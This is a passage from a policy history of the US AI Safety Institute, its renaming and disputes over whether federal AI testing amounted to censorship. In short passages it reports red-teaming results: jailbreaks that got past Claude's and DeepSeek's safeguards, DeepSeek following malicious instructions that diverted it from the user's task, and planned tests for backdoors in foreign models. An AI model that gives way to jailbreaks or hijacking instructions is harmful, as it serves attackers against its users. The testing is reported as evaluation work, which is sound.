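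Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican who sat on the subcommittee, later drew on both reports to promote a bill. Hageman (2026), in *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI*, repeats the accusations about NSF and about pressure on developers without adding new cases. Her Preventing AI Censorship Act would let people sue officials who use AI to violate their speech rights. As she describes it, the bill addresses the first accusation but mostly does not address the second. The JAWBONE Act, which covers coercion of companies that provide AI systems, more closely addresses the complaint in *Censorship's Next Frontier*.

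### The Media Research Center's list

In March 2025 MRC Free Speech America (2025) published a list of 57 "censorship initiatives" that it attributed to the Biden administration. The list includes nearly every body covered so far in this history. NSF's Convergence Accelerator is number 5, the Board is number 6, and Biden's AI order and the US institute are together number 7. CISA appears under number 2, where MRC Free Speech America's *Initiative #2* (2025) names it among the agencies that allegedly colluded with a British government counter-disinformation unit.

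MRC Free Speech America (2025) gives its entries for the Board and the AI order the same label, "Policy or rulemaking". Its last entry lists six "known censors" who were still in government or might return to it, including Nina Jankowicz, the Board's former director, and Laurie Locascio, a former director of NIST, the US institute's parent agency.

Placing the bodies side by side creates an impression that the entries don't support. MRC Free Speech America's *Initiative #7* quotes the institute's goal as "developing and disseminating AI safety practices" and then adds, in its own words, "for restricting the information AI algorithms provided". The quoted goal doesn't mention restricting information. The group then argues that such a policy "necessitates subjective determinations on what speech to favor". That would follow if the practices were meant to restrict information, but the group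 gives no example of the institute restricting an answer.

The rest of the entry is weaker still. MRC Free Speech America says the order encouraged a 270-day pause on work on open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify, so that Google could catch up with "open source AI competitors like OpenAI and Meta". But OpenAI, like Google, kept its leading models closed at the time. The order gave the Commerce Department 270 days to report on openly available models and did not require anyone to stop releasing them in the meantime. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which the American, British and Singaporean institutes later tested together, days before the period ended. The group also complains that Google's Gemini model censors conservative ideas. Even if it does, that is Google's decision about its own product, and the group offers no evidence that an official asked for it.

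MRC Free Speech America published the list about seven weeks after Trump had revoked the order. By then only NIST's guidance and the institute remained, and the group named the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, and its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, among the "key individuals". The group has since extended the label further. Its page *57 Biden Administration Censorship Initiatives*, which gathers stories related to the list, includes one about how David Sacks, Trump's AI and cryptocurrency adviser, scrutinized the AI developer Anthropic's ties to former Biden officials, including its hiring.

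### The Senate committee's argument

Cruz's staff made a more careful case in September 2025, in the report that accuses CISA of becoming "the Thought Police". Most of it concerns social media, but near the end the staff turn to AI, and their conclusion offers CISA's history as a warning about what would have come next. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. Congress created CISA with broad bipartisan support to protect national security, and officials turned it into an agency that polices speech.
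2. Federal AI programmes have mandates to prevent "harms" that are vague enough to cover lawful speech, and the Biden administration had begun to build a censorship system out of them.
3. Congress should therefore stop these programmes from curtailing speech before it considers any new AI regulation.

CISA's record supports part of the first premise. Both chambers passed its founding law unanimously, and the committee has a good argument that the law gave the agency no authority over false claims. But the dates don't support the claim that the agency gradually strayed from its mission. DHS set up the task force on foreign influence before CISA existed, as the staff acknowledge in their conclusion, and CISA inherited the work when it opened. The law Congress passed did not mention this work. The lesson for AI is narrower than the committee's and possibly more useful. When lawmakers leave a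 sensitive activity out of a statute, officials may treat the omission as permission.

The claim of bipartisan support fits the US institute poorly, because Congress never voted to create it. It fits the committee's other example, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a little better. The NAIRR is an NSF-led scheme to give researchers and students access to the computing power that large companies have. Supporters had described it to lawmakers as a way to widen access and train talent, and the committee complains that it became something else under Biden. But in January 2021 Congress only told NSF to form a task force to consider the idea, and Biden set up the NAIRR itself through his executive order. The staff omit this step, which matters to their argument, when they call the NAIRR a programme "established by Congress".

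### The evidence about AI bodies

The second premise contains two claims, one about vagueness and one about how officials were using it. The staff's best evidence is on vagueness. In its 2024 profile for managing the risks of generative AI, which produces text and images, NIST advises developers to watch for "Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content", harmful bias, and obscene or degrading material. Under the heading "Information Integrity", it also lists the risk that a model may not distinguish fact from opinion, or may make large disinformation campaigns easier to run.

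Some of this is ordinary product quality, since a model that presents an opinion as a fact is a worse product whatever the opinion is. But American law protects most hateful speech, and the word "disinformation" badly damaged the Board. An official who wanted developers to suppress a political view could cite language in the profile.

The committee is also right that Biden's definition of red-teaming broadened the term. Security specialists had used it for simulated attacks by hackers, but Biden's definition included "harmful or discriminatory outputs". The institute repeated that definition in its January 2025 draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models, so the institute itself, and not just its parent agency, used a term that could be stretched to cover opinions. The committee's staff go too far when they write that the definition extends to "misinformation operations", since the text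 they quote does not mention misinformation.

NIST's profile is voluntary, so the committee needed more evidence that officials were using it to control developers. The staff write that the profile was "not merely guidance" and point to Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a testing programme that NIST launched in May 2024. They say the administration "required" companies that had signed a voluntary White House pledge to go through ARIA's tests. The footnote cites the institute's agreements with the developers Anthropic and OpenAI, a White House announcement of voluntary commitments, and a draft plan for an ARIA pilot. The passages the staff quote from these documents don't show that any company had to take part or faced a penalty for declining. The staff also attribute ARIA to the institute, although the press release they cite for it is headed "NIST Launches ARIA".

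Their evidence on the NAIRR has a similar gap. They write that the task force's final report, published in January 2023 after 11 public meetings, "made clear" how officials would use the NAIRR to monitor speech. The passages they quote recommend responsible research practices, attention to diversity in every part of the scheme, and work on reducing bias. None of them describes monitoring speech, though a reader may well object to their politics. As evidence of where the NAIRR was heading by the end of 2024, the staff cite a project at the University of California, Berkeley, whose researchers were testing how well language models can measure things such as income inequality and the representation of race in stories. That study tests whether a tool works, and it is hard to see whose speech it would restrict.

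The staff also accuse DHS of planning to censor AI, citing two memos by its general counsel, Jonathan Meyer, about the department's legal group on emerging technology. They are right that Meyer did not mention the First Amendment in the 2023 memo, an odd omission so soon after the disputes over the Board and CISA. But he described the group's job as giving lawyers a forum and keeping their advice consistent on DHS's own use of new technology. In the 2024 memo he added that the department was protecting the country from the misuse of AI. The passages the committee quotes contain no plan to influence what an AI system says.

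The staff concede that the Biden administration "stopped short" of carrying out its AI agenda at DHS. They say NIST and NSF were building something "capable of" censoring the inputs and outputs of AI systems. They call it "likely a matter of time" before the administration restricted what models could output, and "plausible" that DHS would have monitored that output. The strongest support for these predictions is that officials had dealt with social media in a similar way.

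On CISA, the committee had emails about Maryland's tweets that show who reported a post, when, and what Twitter did next. Cruz's staff, Hageman and the Media Research Center describe nothing comparable for an AI body. None of them identifies an answer that an official asked a developer to suppress, or a model that a developer changed at an official's request. They also repeat one another, which makes the evidence look more plentiful than it is. Cruz's staff cite both House reports, and Hageman restates both. In 2024 the committee wrote to technology companies including Meta and Google, which also build AI models, but the replies it printed from those two are about CISA and content moderation, not AI testing.

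### What carries over from CISA

The comparison with CISA is strongest on how easily the meaning of key terms can expand. "Critical infrastructure" began with voting machines and databases, but three years after the agency opened, its director was talking about "cognitive infrastructure". "Harm" is even easier to broaden. Almost any speech that someone dislikes can be said to harm somebody, so the word does little to keep an institute's work from spreading from nerve agents to opinions. Critics can make this point without showing bad faith, and nothing in CISA's history suggests that good intentions prevent such expansion.

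AI institutes also resemble CISA in relying on voluntary cooperation. Companies could ignore CISA's reports, and developers can decline to work with an institute. This makes coercion less likely, but it also leaves no formal order to challenge in court. The public may learn about improper pressure only if a company complains, and a company that wants good relations with the federal government has reasons not to.

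An institute's parent department also matters, as it did with DHS. The US institute has no power to punish a developer, but its parent, the Commerce Department, controls exports of the advanced chips that AI depends on. In September 2024 Commerce also proposed a rule, cited by Cruz's staff, that would have required developers of the largest models to report to it. A developer that receives a suggestion from the institute may therefore consider its relations with the whole department. No document in this dispute shows a developer doing so, but the Rhode Island commission in *Bantam Books* also relied on another body's power to punish.

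The comparison fails because CISA forwarded posts that particular people had already published, whereas an evaluator only records a model's answers. Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects what a model writes. Even if it fully protects a developer's choices about a model, testing the model restricts nothing by itself. A speech problem would arise if an official used the results to press the developer to change how the model handles a lawful subject.

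Such pressure would leave no deleted post, but a researcher with access to the model from before and after the government's tests could ask both versions the same questions and see whether the answers had moved in a political direction. Developers change their models for many reasons, so a shift would not prove that an official had caused it. The plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri* lost because of much the same difficulty. The researcher would therefore also need records of what the institute had asked for.

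The committee's first recommendation, for transparency about agencies' communications with private companies on matters that may affect speech, therefore suits AI institutes better than its fourth. The fourth asks Congress to prevent AI programmes from "curtailing speech" in the name of addressing harms, without explaining what would count. Instructions for making a nerve agent are words, so a strict reading could stop an institute from telling a developer that its model gives them out too easily, while a loose reading would let officials call a political request a safety request. A more precise limit would forbid officials to ask developers to change how a model treats lawful opinions, without restricting tests for weapons and hacking risks.

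The committee's best reason for acting early is that agencies can misuse such power "regardless of who occupies the White House". A limit written only against what Biden's appointees called harm would not restrain a later administration, Republican or Democratic, that defined harm differently.

Cruz's staff wanted to restrict the US institute but did not ask Congress to close it. When the Trump administration renamed the institute in June 2025, MRC Free Speech America updated its entry to complain that officials had "simply rebranded it" instead of dismantling it.

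## The US AI Safety Institute, from its founding to its renaming in June 2025

### A testing office without a statute

The Commerce Department announced the US institute on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed his executive order on AI. *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) lists three jobs for it, which were to help write standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models, set standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and give researchers places to study new risks. Only the work on AI-generated content was close to the subjects that had caused DHS so much trouble.

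The institute's parent agency, NIST, writes measurement standards that companies may adopt or ignore. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) compares the institute's job to NIST's testing of facial recognition software. Since 2017, developers have voluntarily submitted algorithms to NIST, which ranks them by how accurately they identify people of different sexes, ages and races. That history made NIST a much less alarming place to put the institute than DHS had been for the Board.

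However, the institute shared the Board's legal weakness. The Commerce Department had set up the institute to help carry out duties assigned by Biden's order, so a later secretary could rename or close it without asking Congress, as Mayorkas had closed the Board.

Congress did fund the institute. A spending package that Biden signed in March 2024 provided "up to $10 million", according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding*. CISA's budget was about 300 times as large. Republican senators Todd Young and Mike Rounds had requested the money with Democrats Martin Heinrich and Maria Cantwell, according to Young's *Young, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). The Board never had such bipartisan support. But a one-year appropriation doesn't set out what an office may do, so the Commerce Department still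 defined the institute's mandate.

In February 2024 the department launched a consortium to advise the institute. It grew from about 200 companies, universities and advocacy groups to about 280. One of its five working groups dealt with synthetic content, meaning text, images, audio or video that software has generated or heavily altered. The others covered risk management, capability evaluations, red-teaming, and safety and security. FedScoop reported in 2026 that NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings or accomplishments. Without them, the public could not check whether officials and companies had agreed there on what chatbots should refuse to discuss.

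### The agreements and the first tests

In August 2024, the institute signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to each company's major new models before and after public release.

The Commerce Department also had a compulsory programme for AI developers, which is easy to confuse with the institute's voluntary one. Under Biden's order, the department used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence, to make developers of the most powerful systems report the results of their own safety tests. They also had to report plans to train powerful models and any computing clusters large enough for the job. This programme was the part of Biden's AI policy that most deserved to be called regulation. The Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order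 on AI* (2024) lists it separately from the institute's testing.

The institute mainly tested for weapons and hacking risks. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, presented its plans in June 2024. Her slides, published with Tabassi's *AI Innovation Lab* (2024), describe its "initial focus" as capabilities that could threaten national security. In November it published its test of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers measured the model's knowledge of biology, its skill at hacking, writing software and AI development, and how well its safeguards held up. They compared it with an earlier Claude and two OpenAI models and found that it had improved in every area. In December they published a similar test of OpenAI's o1, without safeguards, and the results were mixed.

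The institute's other projects had the same emphasis. In October 2024 it asked the public for information on AI models used in chemistry and biology. That month Biden made it the centre of the government's testing of advanced models. In November the institute set up a taskforce that included the Defense and Energy departments and the National Security Agency, and NIST listed conventional military capabilities among the taskforce's subjects.

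The safeguards test is the part of this work closest to content moderation, because it measured whether a model refuses requests. The testers used publicly known "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's restrictions, and reported that Claude "provided answers that should have been prevented". Anthropic had set those restrictions itself, and Brookings mentions no case in which the institute asked the company to prohibit another subject.

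But the method would work for any subject. A tester could use it to measure how reliably a model withholds an argument against vaccine mandates as well as a recipe for a toxin. The test covered weapons and hacking only because the institute chose those subjects, and no law restricted its choice.

### "Information integrity" in the risk profile

Critics found most of their evidence about AI and speech in NIST's generative AI profile, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024, AI 600-1). It lists twelve risks, from help with chemical weapons to copyright infringement, and suggests ways to manage them.

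The eighth risk in the profile is "information integrity". The definition, which NIST took from a 2022 White House research plan, is very broad and covers how people create, exchange and consume information throughout society. According to the profile, high-integrity information is accurate and verifiable, "distinguishes fact from fiction, opinion, and inference", acknowledges uncertainties, and can be traced to its sources. Most campaign speeches and many honest opinion columns would fail that standard, so an official who applied it strictly to chatbots could object to a lot of lawful argument.

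NIST's examples are much narrower than its definition. It warns that models invent facts and present them confidently, and that propagandists can produce fakes cheaply and aim them at particular groups. The profile's one detailed case is an AI-generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon, which spread online and briefly pushed down the stock market. The section distinguishes misinformation from disinformation by intent, as CISA did, but omits malinformation, the category that had made CISA's vocabulary suspect.

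The passages on hate and bias deal more with matters of opinion. One risk in the profile is the difficulty of controlling "public exposure to offensive or hateful language", most of which the First Amendment protects. Under harmful bias, NIST says that image generators asked for pictures of chief executives, doctors or judges show too few women and members of racial minorities. In the same section, it notes that models often work less well in languages other than English, a defect that engineers can measure. But how many of the chief executives in generated pictures should be women is partly a question of values, since a picture can reflect the world as it is or as someone thinks it should be. NIST partly acknowledges this in a footnote, where it says people may disagree about the baseline for measuring harm.

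NIST invites companies to adapt the profile to their own needs. The public working group that advised on it concentrated on governance, tracking where content comes from, testing before release, and disclosing incidents, and NIST says the profile's suggested actions mainly address these four subjects. None of them is a rule about opinions, although a company could test for hateful answers.

The institute did not write this profile, for which NIST lists its AI Innovation Lab, part of the Information Technology Laboratory, as the contact. But Elham Tabassi, whom Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had named as the institute's first chief technology officer, worked on the profile and was presenting the Lab's work by June 2024. The Commerce Department's one-year review also credits the institute and NIST jointly with the voluntary guidance on generative AI. Critics who blamed the institute for the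 profile were therefore wrong about the office, but the department had made that mistake easy to make.

### The guidance on synthetic content

The institute put its own name on AI 100-4, the guidance on synthetic content. Biden's order had asked for a report on authenticating, labelling and detecting such material. NIST published a draft, *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content*, in April 2024, and the institute released the final version that November.

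The draft covers two main techniques. The first is provenance tracking, or recording where a piece of content came from. A camera or an image generator can attach a record of the content's origin, called metadata, or embed a watermark, which can be a visible icon or a hidden signal that only software can read. A platform or a reader can then check for the metadata or watermark.

The second technique is detection, in which software, sometimes with human help, examines a picture or recording for signs that AI made it. The draft warns that laypeople may find the results hard to interpret, and suggests leaving detection to analysts and organisations such as social media platforms.

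Neither technique can show whether a claim is true. A watermark can show that a program drew a picture of a politician, but not whether the politician did what the picture shows. The draft describes malinformation without using the word, warning that people can mislead others by taking genuine content out of context. It offers no technical fix and points to education instead. CISA's officials would have been easier to defend if they had written about context in the same way.

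The guidance could still affect lawful speech indirectly, because a platform that can detect AI-generated posts can demote all of them, including satire. The platform would make that decision, and users would know which policy to object to.

The draft discusses preventing the creation of only two kinds of content: sexual images of children and intimate images of adults who haven't consented. Developers can remove such images from a model's training data, block prompts that ask for them, and check the model's output before the user sees it. They can also compare pictures with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. A developer could use the same filters against political images, but the draft doesn't suggest it.

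The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group with reason to object to any threat to free expression, recommended changes to the draft but expected the report to help government, industry and civil society groups (CDT, 2024). It also praised NIST for stressing that none of the techniques is a complete solution.

People from elsewhere in NIST seem to have done much of the writing. Six people wrote the final version (Chandra, Dunietz and colleagues, 2024). Two of them had worked on the risk profile, and three others belonged to a team that appears in Tabassi's slides on the Lab. The institute's list of publications therefore overstates how much of its own effort went into synthetic content.

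The institute also led an international appeal for research on synthetic content. Governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million. The US government's share was $3.8 million from the US Agency for International Development, for AI work in partner countries that included synthetic content. The research agenda covered the reliability of watermarks and other labels, and safeguards against harmful fakes. Paying for this research resembles what critics have called government funding of censorship, but such labels don't rank publishers by how far advertisers should trust them, as NewsGuard's ratings do.

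### January to March 2025

When Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, he cancelled the duties that the institute existed to support. The institute itself stayed open because the Commerce Department had set it up separately. In a second order later that week, Trump gave officials 180 days to review everything the government had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American dominance in AI.

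Kelly left in early February. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California who had led the House task force on AI, still wanted to keep the institute. He had tried in 2024 to establish it by law, and that February he promised to try again. Brookings also urged Congress to make it permanent. A law would have given the institute a mandate that a commerce secretary couldn't change without Congress.

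In March NIST sent new instructions to the institute's outside scientific partners. *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* (Smith, 2025), citing a Wired report, says that NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the list of skills it expected and asked partners to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". The wording resembles Trump's January order, which called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reported that by April the directive had begun to reach government scientists too.

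Smith's title states her objection that bias is a matter for science. She is partly right, because researchers can measure whether a model understands one dialect worse than another, and NIST had been measuring similar gaps in facial recognition for years. Her objection applies less well to the imaginary chief executives. Dropping "AI fairness" risked discarding the measurable problems along with the political ones.

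The phrase "ideological bias" has the same weakness as "harmful bias", because people disagree along party lines about which answers it covers. The instruction is also the clearest case under either president of officials asking the institute's partners to work on the political slant of models' answers. It isn't censorship by the standard applied to Biden's officials, because nobody has identified a lawful answer that the instruction caused a developer to suppress. But anyone alarmed by the 2024 profile on this ground should be at least as alarmed by the 2025 instruction.

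### Lutnick's announcement

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he said that for far too long "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national ..." He added, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards."

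Lutnick did not say who had been censored, who had censored them, or which standards he meant. The statement does not mention censorship again. It lists six tasks for the renamed institute but includes no rule about officials' dealings with developers over speech. The complaint about national security is also odd, since he went on to make national security the main subject of the institute's work.

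| Subject | Mandate under Biden | Mandate of June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | Voluntary agreements; first focus on national security | Voluntary agreements; focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber, biological and chemical threats | Kept, with a narrower stated scope |
| Standards and guidance | Standards for safety, security and testing | Guidelines on security; help for industry with voluntary standards | Kept, without "safety" |
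| AI-generated content | Standards for authenticating it; guidance on detecting it | No mention | Dropped |
| Research | Basic research, including on how models work inside | Joint research with industry on using and securing commercial AI | Narrower |
| Outside partners | Industry, universities and civil society | Industry, as its "primary point of contact" in government | Narrower |
| Other agencies | Testing with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence bodies | Much the same list, plus the White House science office | Kept |
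| Foreign AI systems | No separate task | Tests for hidden "backdoors" and malign foreign influence; assessments of the international AI race | Added |
| Foreign governments | Common approaches with allied institutes | Guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation; secure American dominance of standards | Changed in purpose |

Most of the institute's testing continued. The trade publication MeriTalk also interpreted the announcement as a change in emphasis that would not abandon safety concerns.

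The clearest cut was to the institute's work on AI-generated content. This was the obvious task to drop if Lutnick wanted to take the institute out of anything resembling disinformation policy, but its guidance mostly concerned labels, fraud and sexual abuse imagery. Some of the most contestable language about speech was in the risk profile, which belonged to another part of NIST and isn't mentioned in Lutnick's statement.

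One of the institute's new tasks, assessing "malign foreign influence" from the use of adversaries' AI systems, resembles earlier disputed work. CISA's task force had worked under almost the same name, and Attorney General Bondi had closed the FBI's task force only four months earlier. There is a good case for the new task. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models had shaken American technology stocks in January, makes chatbots that refuse to answer questions about Tiananmen Square, and Americans who use them may want to know that. To report on it, testers have to decide which political answers a model slants or withholds. The risk to Americans' speech is small because the testers would be judging a foreign company's product, but they would be using the same skill that worried Cruz's staff.

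The statement also says that the institute will regularly work with the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's controls on chip exports. That gives developers a little more reason to treat the institute's suggestions as instructions.

### Censorship or lighter regulation

Lutnick complained of both censorship and regulation, but the rest of his statement supports the complaint about regulation much more. Regulation comes up again in the task about foreign governments. The headline calls the new body "pro-innovation", and the January order aimed to remove barriers to American AI. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) described the change as a turn towards national security and deregulation, and linked it to a proposed ten-year moratorium on new state AI rules.

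Neither complaint fits the institute very well. It could not fine a company or delay a model's release, and a developer that disliked its tests could stop taking part. The compulsory reports had been a burden, and Brookings notes that many people criticised Biden's use of the Defense Production Act to obtain them. But the reports lost their legal basis when Trump revoked the order in January, so by June Lutnick had no such burden left to lift at the institute.

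Competition with China explains more of the new mandate than either complaint does. It accounts for the tests of foreign models, the assessments of the AI race and the ambition to dominate international standards. The censorship charge accounts, at most, for the loss of the work on AI-generated content and for the March instructions to partners. It also let Lutnick present a modest reorganisation as a break with Biden. He could keep the tests that the security agencies wanted and tell conservatives that he had ended something they hated.

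Lutnick neither ordered officials to publish what they asked developers to change nor forbade them to raise lawful opinions, though a secretary mainly worried about censorship could have done either. Seven weeks after the renaming, Trump signed an order requiring AI companies that do business with the government to strip their models of "ideological agendas", as Michigan Public (2025) reported.

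## The renamed US institute, June 2025 to late 2026

### The Action Plan and the "woke AI" order

Trump signed that order on 23 July 2025, the same day his administration published *America's AI Action Plan*. The plan's part on free speech has three instructions about the content of AI systems. NIST had to remove references to misinformation, diversity programmes and climate change from its AI risk framework. Agencies could buy large language models, the systems behind chatbots, only from developers who kept them free of "top-down ideological bias". The institute had to study whether leading Chinese models repeated Chinese Communist Party (CCP) talking points or censored their answers, and publish the results where appropriate.

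Removing references to misinformation from the framework would mostly affect the information integrity section of its companion, the 2024 generative AI profile. An administration is allowed to do this because guidance is the government's own speech. But the change would affect only the vocabulary, and officials would be as free as before to press a developer about a political answer without citing that term.

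The administration told NIST to stop advising companies about false claims, and told the institute, which is part of NIST, to start looking for them in Chinese models. The two instructions are consistent if what matters is where a claim comes from. Critics had faulted CISA for forwarding posts without checking whether the author was foreign, and the plan made the distinction they wanted between foreign and domestic sources.

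The instruction about purchasing became the order Trump signed that day, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It sets two conditions for language models that agencies buy. A model must be truthful, which includes being historically accurate and admitting uncertainty. It must also be neutral, meaning developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily find out about them. Trump's examples include an image generator that changed the race or sex of the Pope and the Founding Fathers. If a company breaks the conditions and doesn't fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the company for removing the system.

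The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had opposed the Board in 2022, objected within weeks that the order would pressure companies into reshaping their models to suit the administration's views. The obvious reply is that the government, as a customer, may choose the software its employees use. Trump also wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate models sold to the public, and the order lets developers meet the neutrality condition by disclosing things like the standing instructions they give their models.

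The reply is weaker if a developer can't afford a separate version of its model for the government, because it might then change everybody's answers to keep a federal contract. The Supreme Court dealt with a related problem in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), when it struck down Congress's requirement that groups taking money to fight HIV abroad adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court found that the requirement reached beyond the programme Congress was paying for. Trump's order covers only the models agencies buy, so a developer would have a harder case than those groups did.

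The order's idea of neutrality is also lopsided. The only ideological dogma it names is diversity, equity and inclusion, so contracting officers have an example of one kind of slant and must guess at the others. Cruz's staff had to argue that NIST's voluntary profile was compulsory in practice, but a contract condition is binding. A critic would still need to find a lawful answer that a developer changed because of the order, the same kind of evidence that Biden's critics lacked.

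The Office of Management and Budget writes the guidance that agencies follow under the order, but the institute has since signed an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's main purchasing agency, to support AI evaluation during procurement, according to a news list from NIST. It isn't clear whether that support will include tests of political neutrality.

### How the institute scored DeepSeek's politics

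The institute published its first evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025, one day after Cruz's staff had warned that federal AI programmes might end up monitoring what AI systems say. The South China Morning Post's *Tech war* linked the evaluation to the Action Plan and noted that the institute called Chinese models "adversary AI".

The institute compared DeepSeek's models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, and most of its findings were about cost and security. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model to reach the same results. DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions designed to divert it from the user's task. When testers used a common jailbreak, it complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests,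 compared with 8% for the American models (NIST, 2025).

For the political part, the testers asked 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, in English and Chinese, and scored the answers against a set of flagged CCP narratives, according to iHLS, a security technology site. In a later evaluation, NIST (2025) defined the resulting "CCP alignment score" as the average percentage of the party's talking points that a model agrees with when asked a question. For example, if a question had ten flagged talking points and the answer repeated one, the answer would score 10%, and the model's score would be the average over all the questions.

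DeepSeek's V3.1 model matched misleading talking points in 5% of its English responses and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. NIST's headline claim was that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. That ratio fits the Chinese responses much better than the English ones, where DeepSeek's rate was about double. iHLS wrote that DeepSeek's answers "consistently reflected" the party's narratives, which is hard to reconcile with the 5% rate in English.

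The American models' 2 to 3% could mean that they sometimes repeat party claims, or that the scoring sometimes produces false matches. Either way, a difference of two or three percentage points in English is small, and the result in Chinese is stronger evidence of a slant. The institute tested models whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download and run, so the slant seems to be in the model itself and not in a filter on DeepSeek's website.

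The score can miss censorship. A model that refuses to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 does not repeat any talking points, so under the published definition it could look less aligned with the party than a model that answers with them. NIST nevertheless labelled the scores in its later evaluation as results on censorship. By then it had also expanded the questions and the flags, and it warned that the new scores were not directly comparable with those in the DeepSeek report.

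Flagging a narrative is an official judgement that a political claim is inaccurate or misleading. That judgement is easy to defend for a denial that soldiers killed protesters in 1989, and harder for an argument about Taiwan's status. People feared the Board because of this kind of judgement. The institute needed a baseline, so it judged OpenAI's and Anthropic's models the same way. A federal office has therefore graded American companies' chatbots on their political answers and published the comparison.

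None of this restricted anyone's speech, and neither NIST's summary nor the press coverage mentions the institute asking any developer to change an answer. The institute published its method, so outsiders could dispute it. But the method, like the safeguards test, would work on other subjects, including a list of narratives about American politics.

### Burns, Fall and the missing reports

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, took charge of the institute in April 2026, and the White House removed him four days later. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article that argues for a stronger institute, attributes his removal partly to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic. Its account doesn't include the censorship charge. The closest link to that charge is the story about David Sacks and Anthropic that the Media Research Center put among its censorship stories.

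By July, amid the quarrel with Anthropic, the Commerce Department had imposed export controls on the company's Mythos and Fable models. The institute seems to have tested one of them days before the model went offline, but Transformer found that the results had little influence on the decision, which the president's advisers were fighting over. Transformer doesn't connect the decision to the models' political output. Still, developers had seen the institute's parent department block a leading company's products, which could make the institute's suggestions harder to refuse.

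Chris Fall replaced Burns and resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would run the institute in the meantime. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked Lutnick for an explanation in a letter on 13 August (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He wrote in one place that Fall had resigned and in another that, according to public reporting, the White House had ousted him. He gave no reason for the departure and did not suggest that it had anything to do with speech.

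Outsiders could also see less of the institute's work. In May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website describing the institute's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. Cruz's staff had made transparency about agencies' dealings with private companies their first recommendation the previous autumn. People who feared that officials might quietly ask a developer to change a chatbot's answers should have been among the first to object, since the agreements are one of the few public records of agencies' dealings with these companies.

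Then in June, according to Transformer, the administration stopped the institute from publishing its assessments of models. Khanna cited a Wall Street Journal story that described the White House as reining in the institute amid growing concern about national security. National security could be a good reason to withhold some assessments, because a detailed account of how well a model hacks may help people who want to hack with it. That reason doesn't apply to findings about propaganda, because learning that a chatbot repeats the party's position on Taiwan doesn't make anyone more dangerous.

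Khanna's main complaint was about propaganda. He cited reports that the institute had stopped publishing information on content manipulation in its latest evaluations of Chinese models, although the Action Plan had told it to look for this. He asked whether it would test future Chinese models for disinformation, misinformation and propaganda. He described the plan's instruction as a way to prevent AI-facilitated "disinformation and misinformation", citing NIST's 2024 profile. Khanna, a Democrat, was asking the Trump administration to carry out its own plan, using terms that the plan had told NIST to delete.

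The halt was not complete. On 17 July NIST (2026) released the institute's assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) opens with the model's overall ability, its hacking skills and its safeguards, which is consistent with Khanna's complaint. Later that month the institute and its British counterpart published a preliminary assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. By mid-November NIST's news list included new guidance from the institute on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing. The halt may have applied only to reports on American models. No reported explanation for the halt includes an accusation that the institute's findings had censored anyone.

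### The new name and the White House

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order adopting the term "super intelligence" for artificial intelligence across the federal government. The institute then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The change in terminology is the only reported reason for the new name. The six tasks listed on NIST's page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, closely follow the ones Lutnick announced in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". They still include assessing "malign foreign influence" from adversaries' systems.

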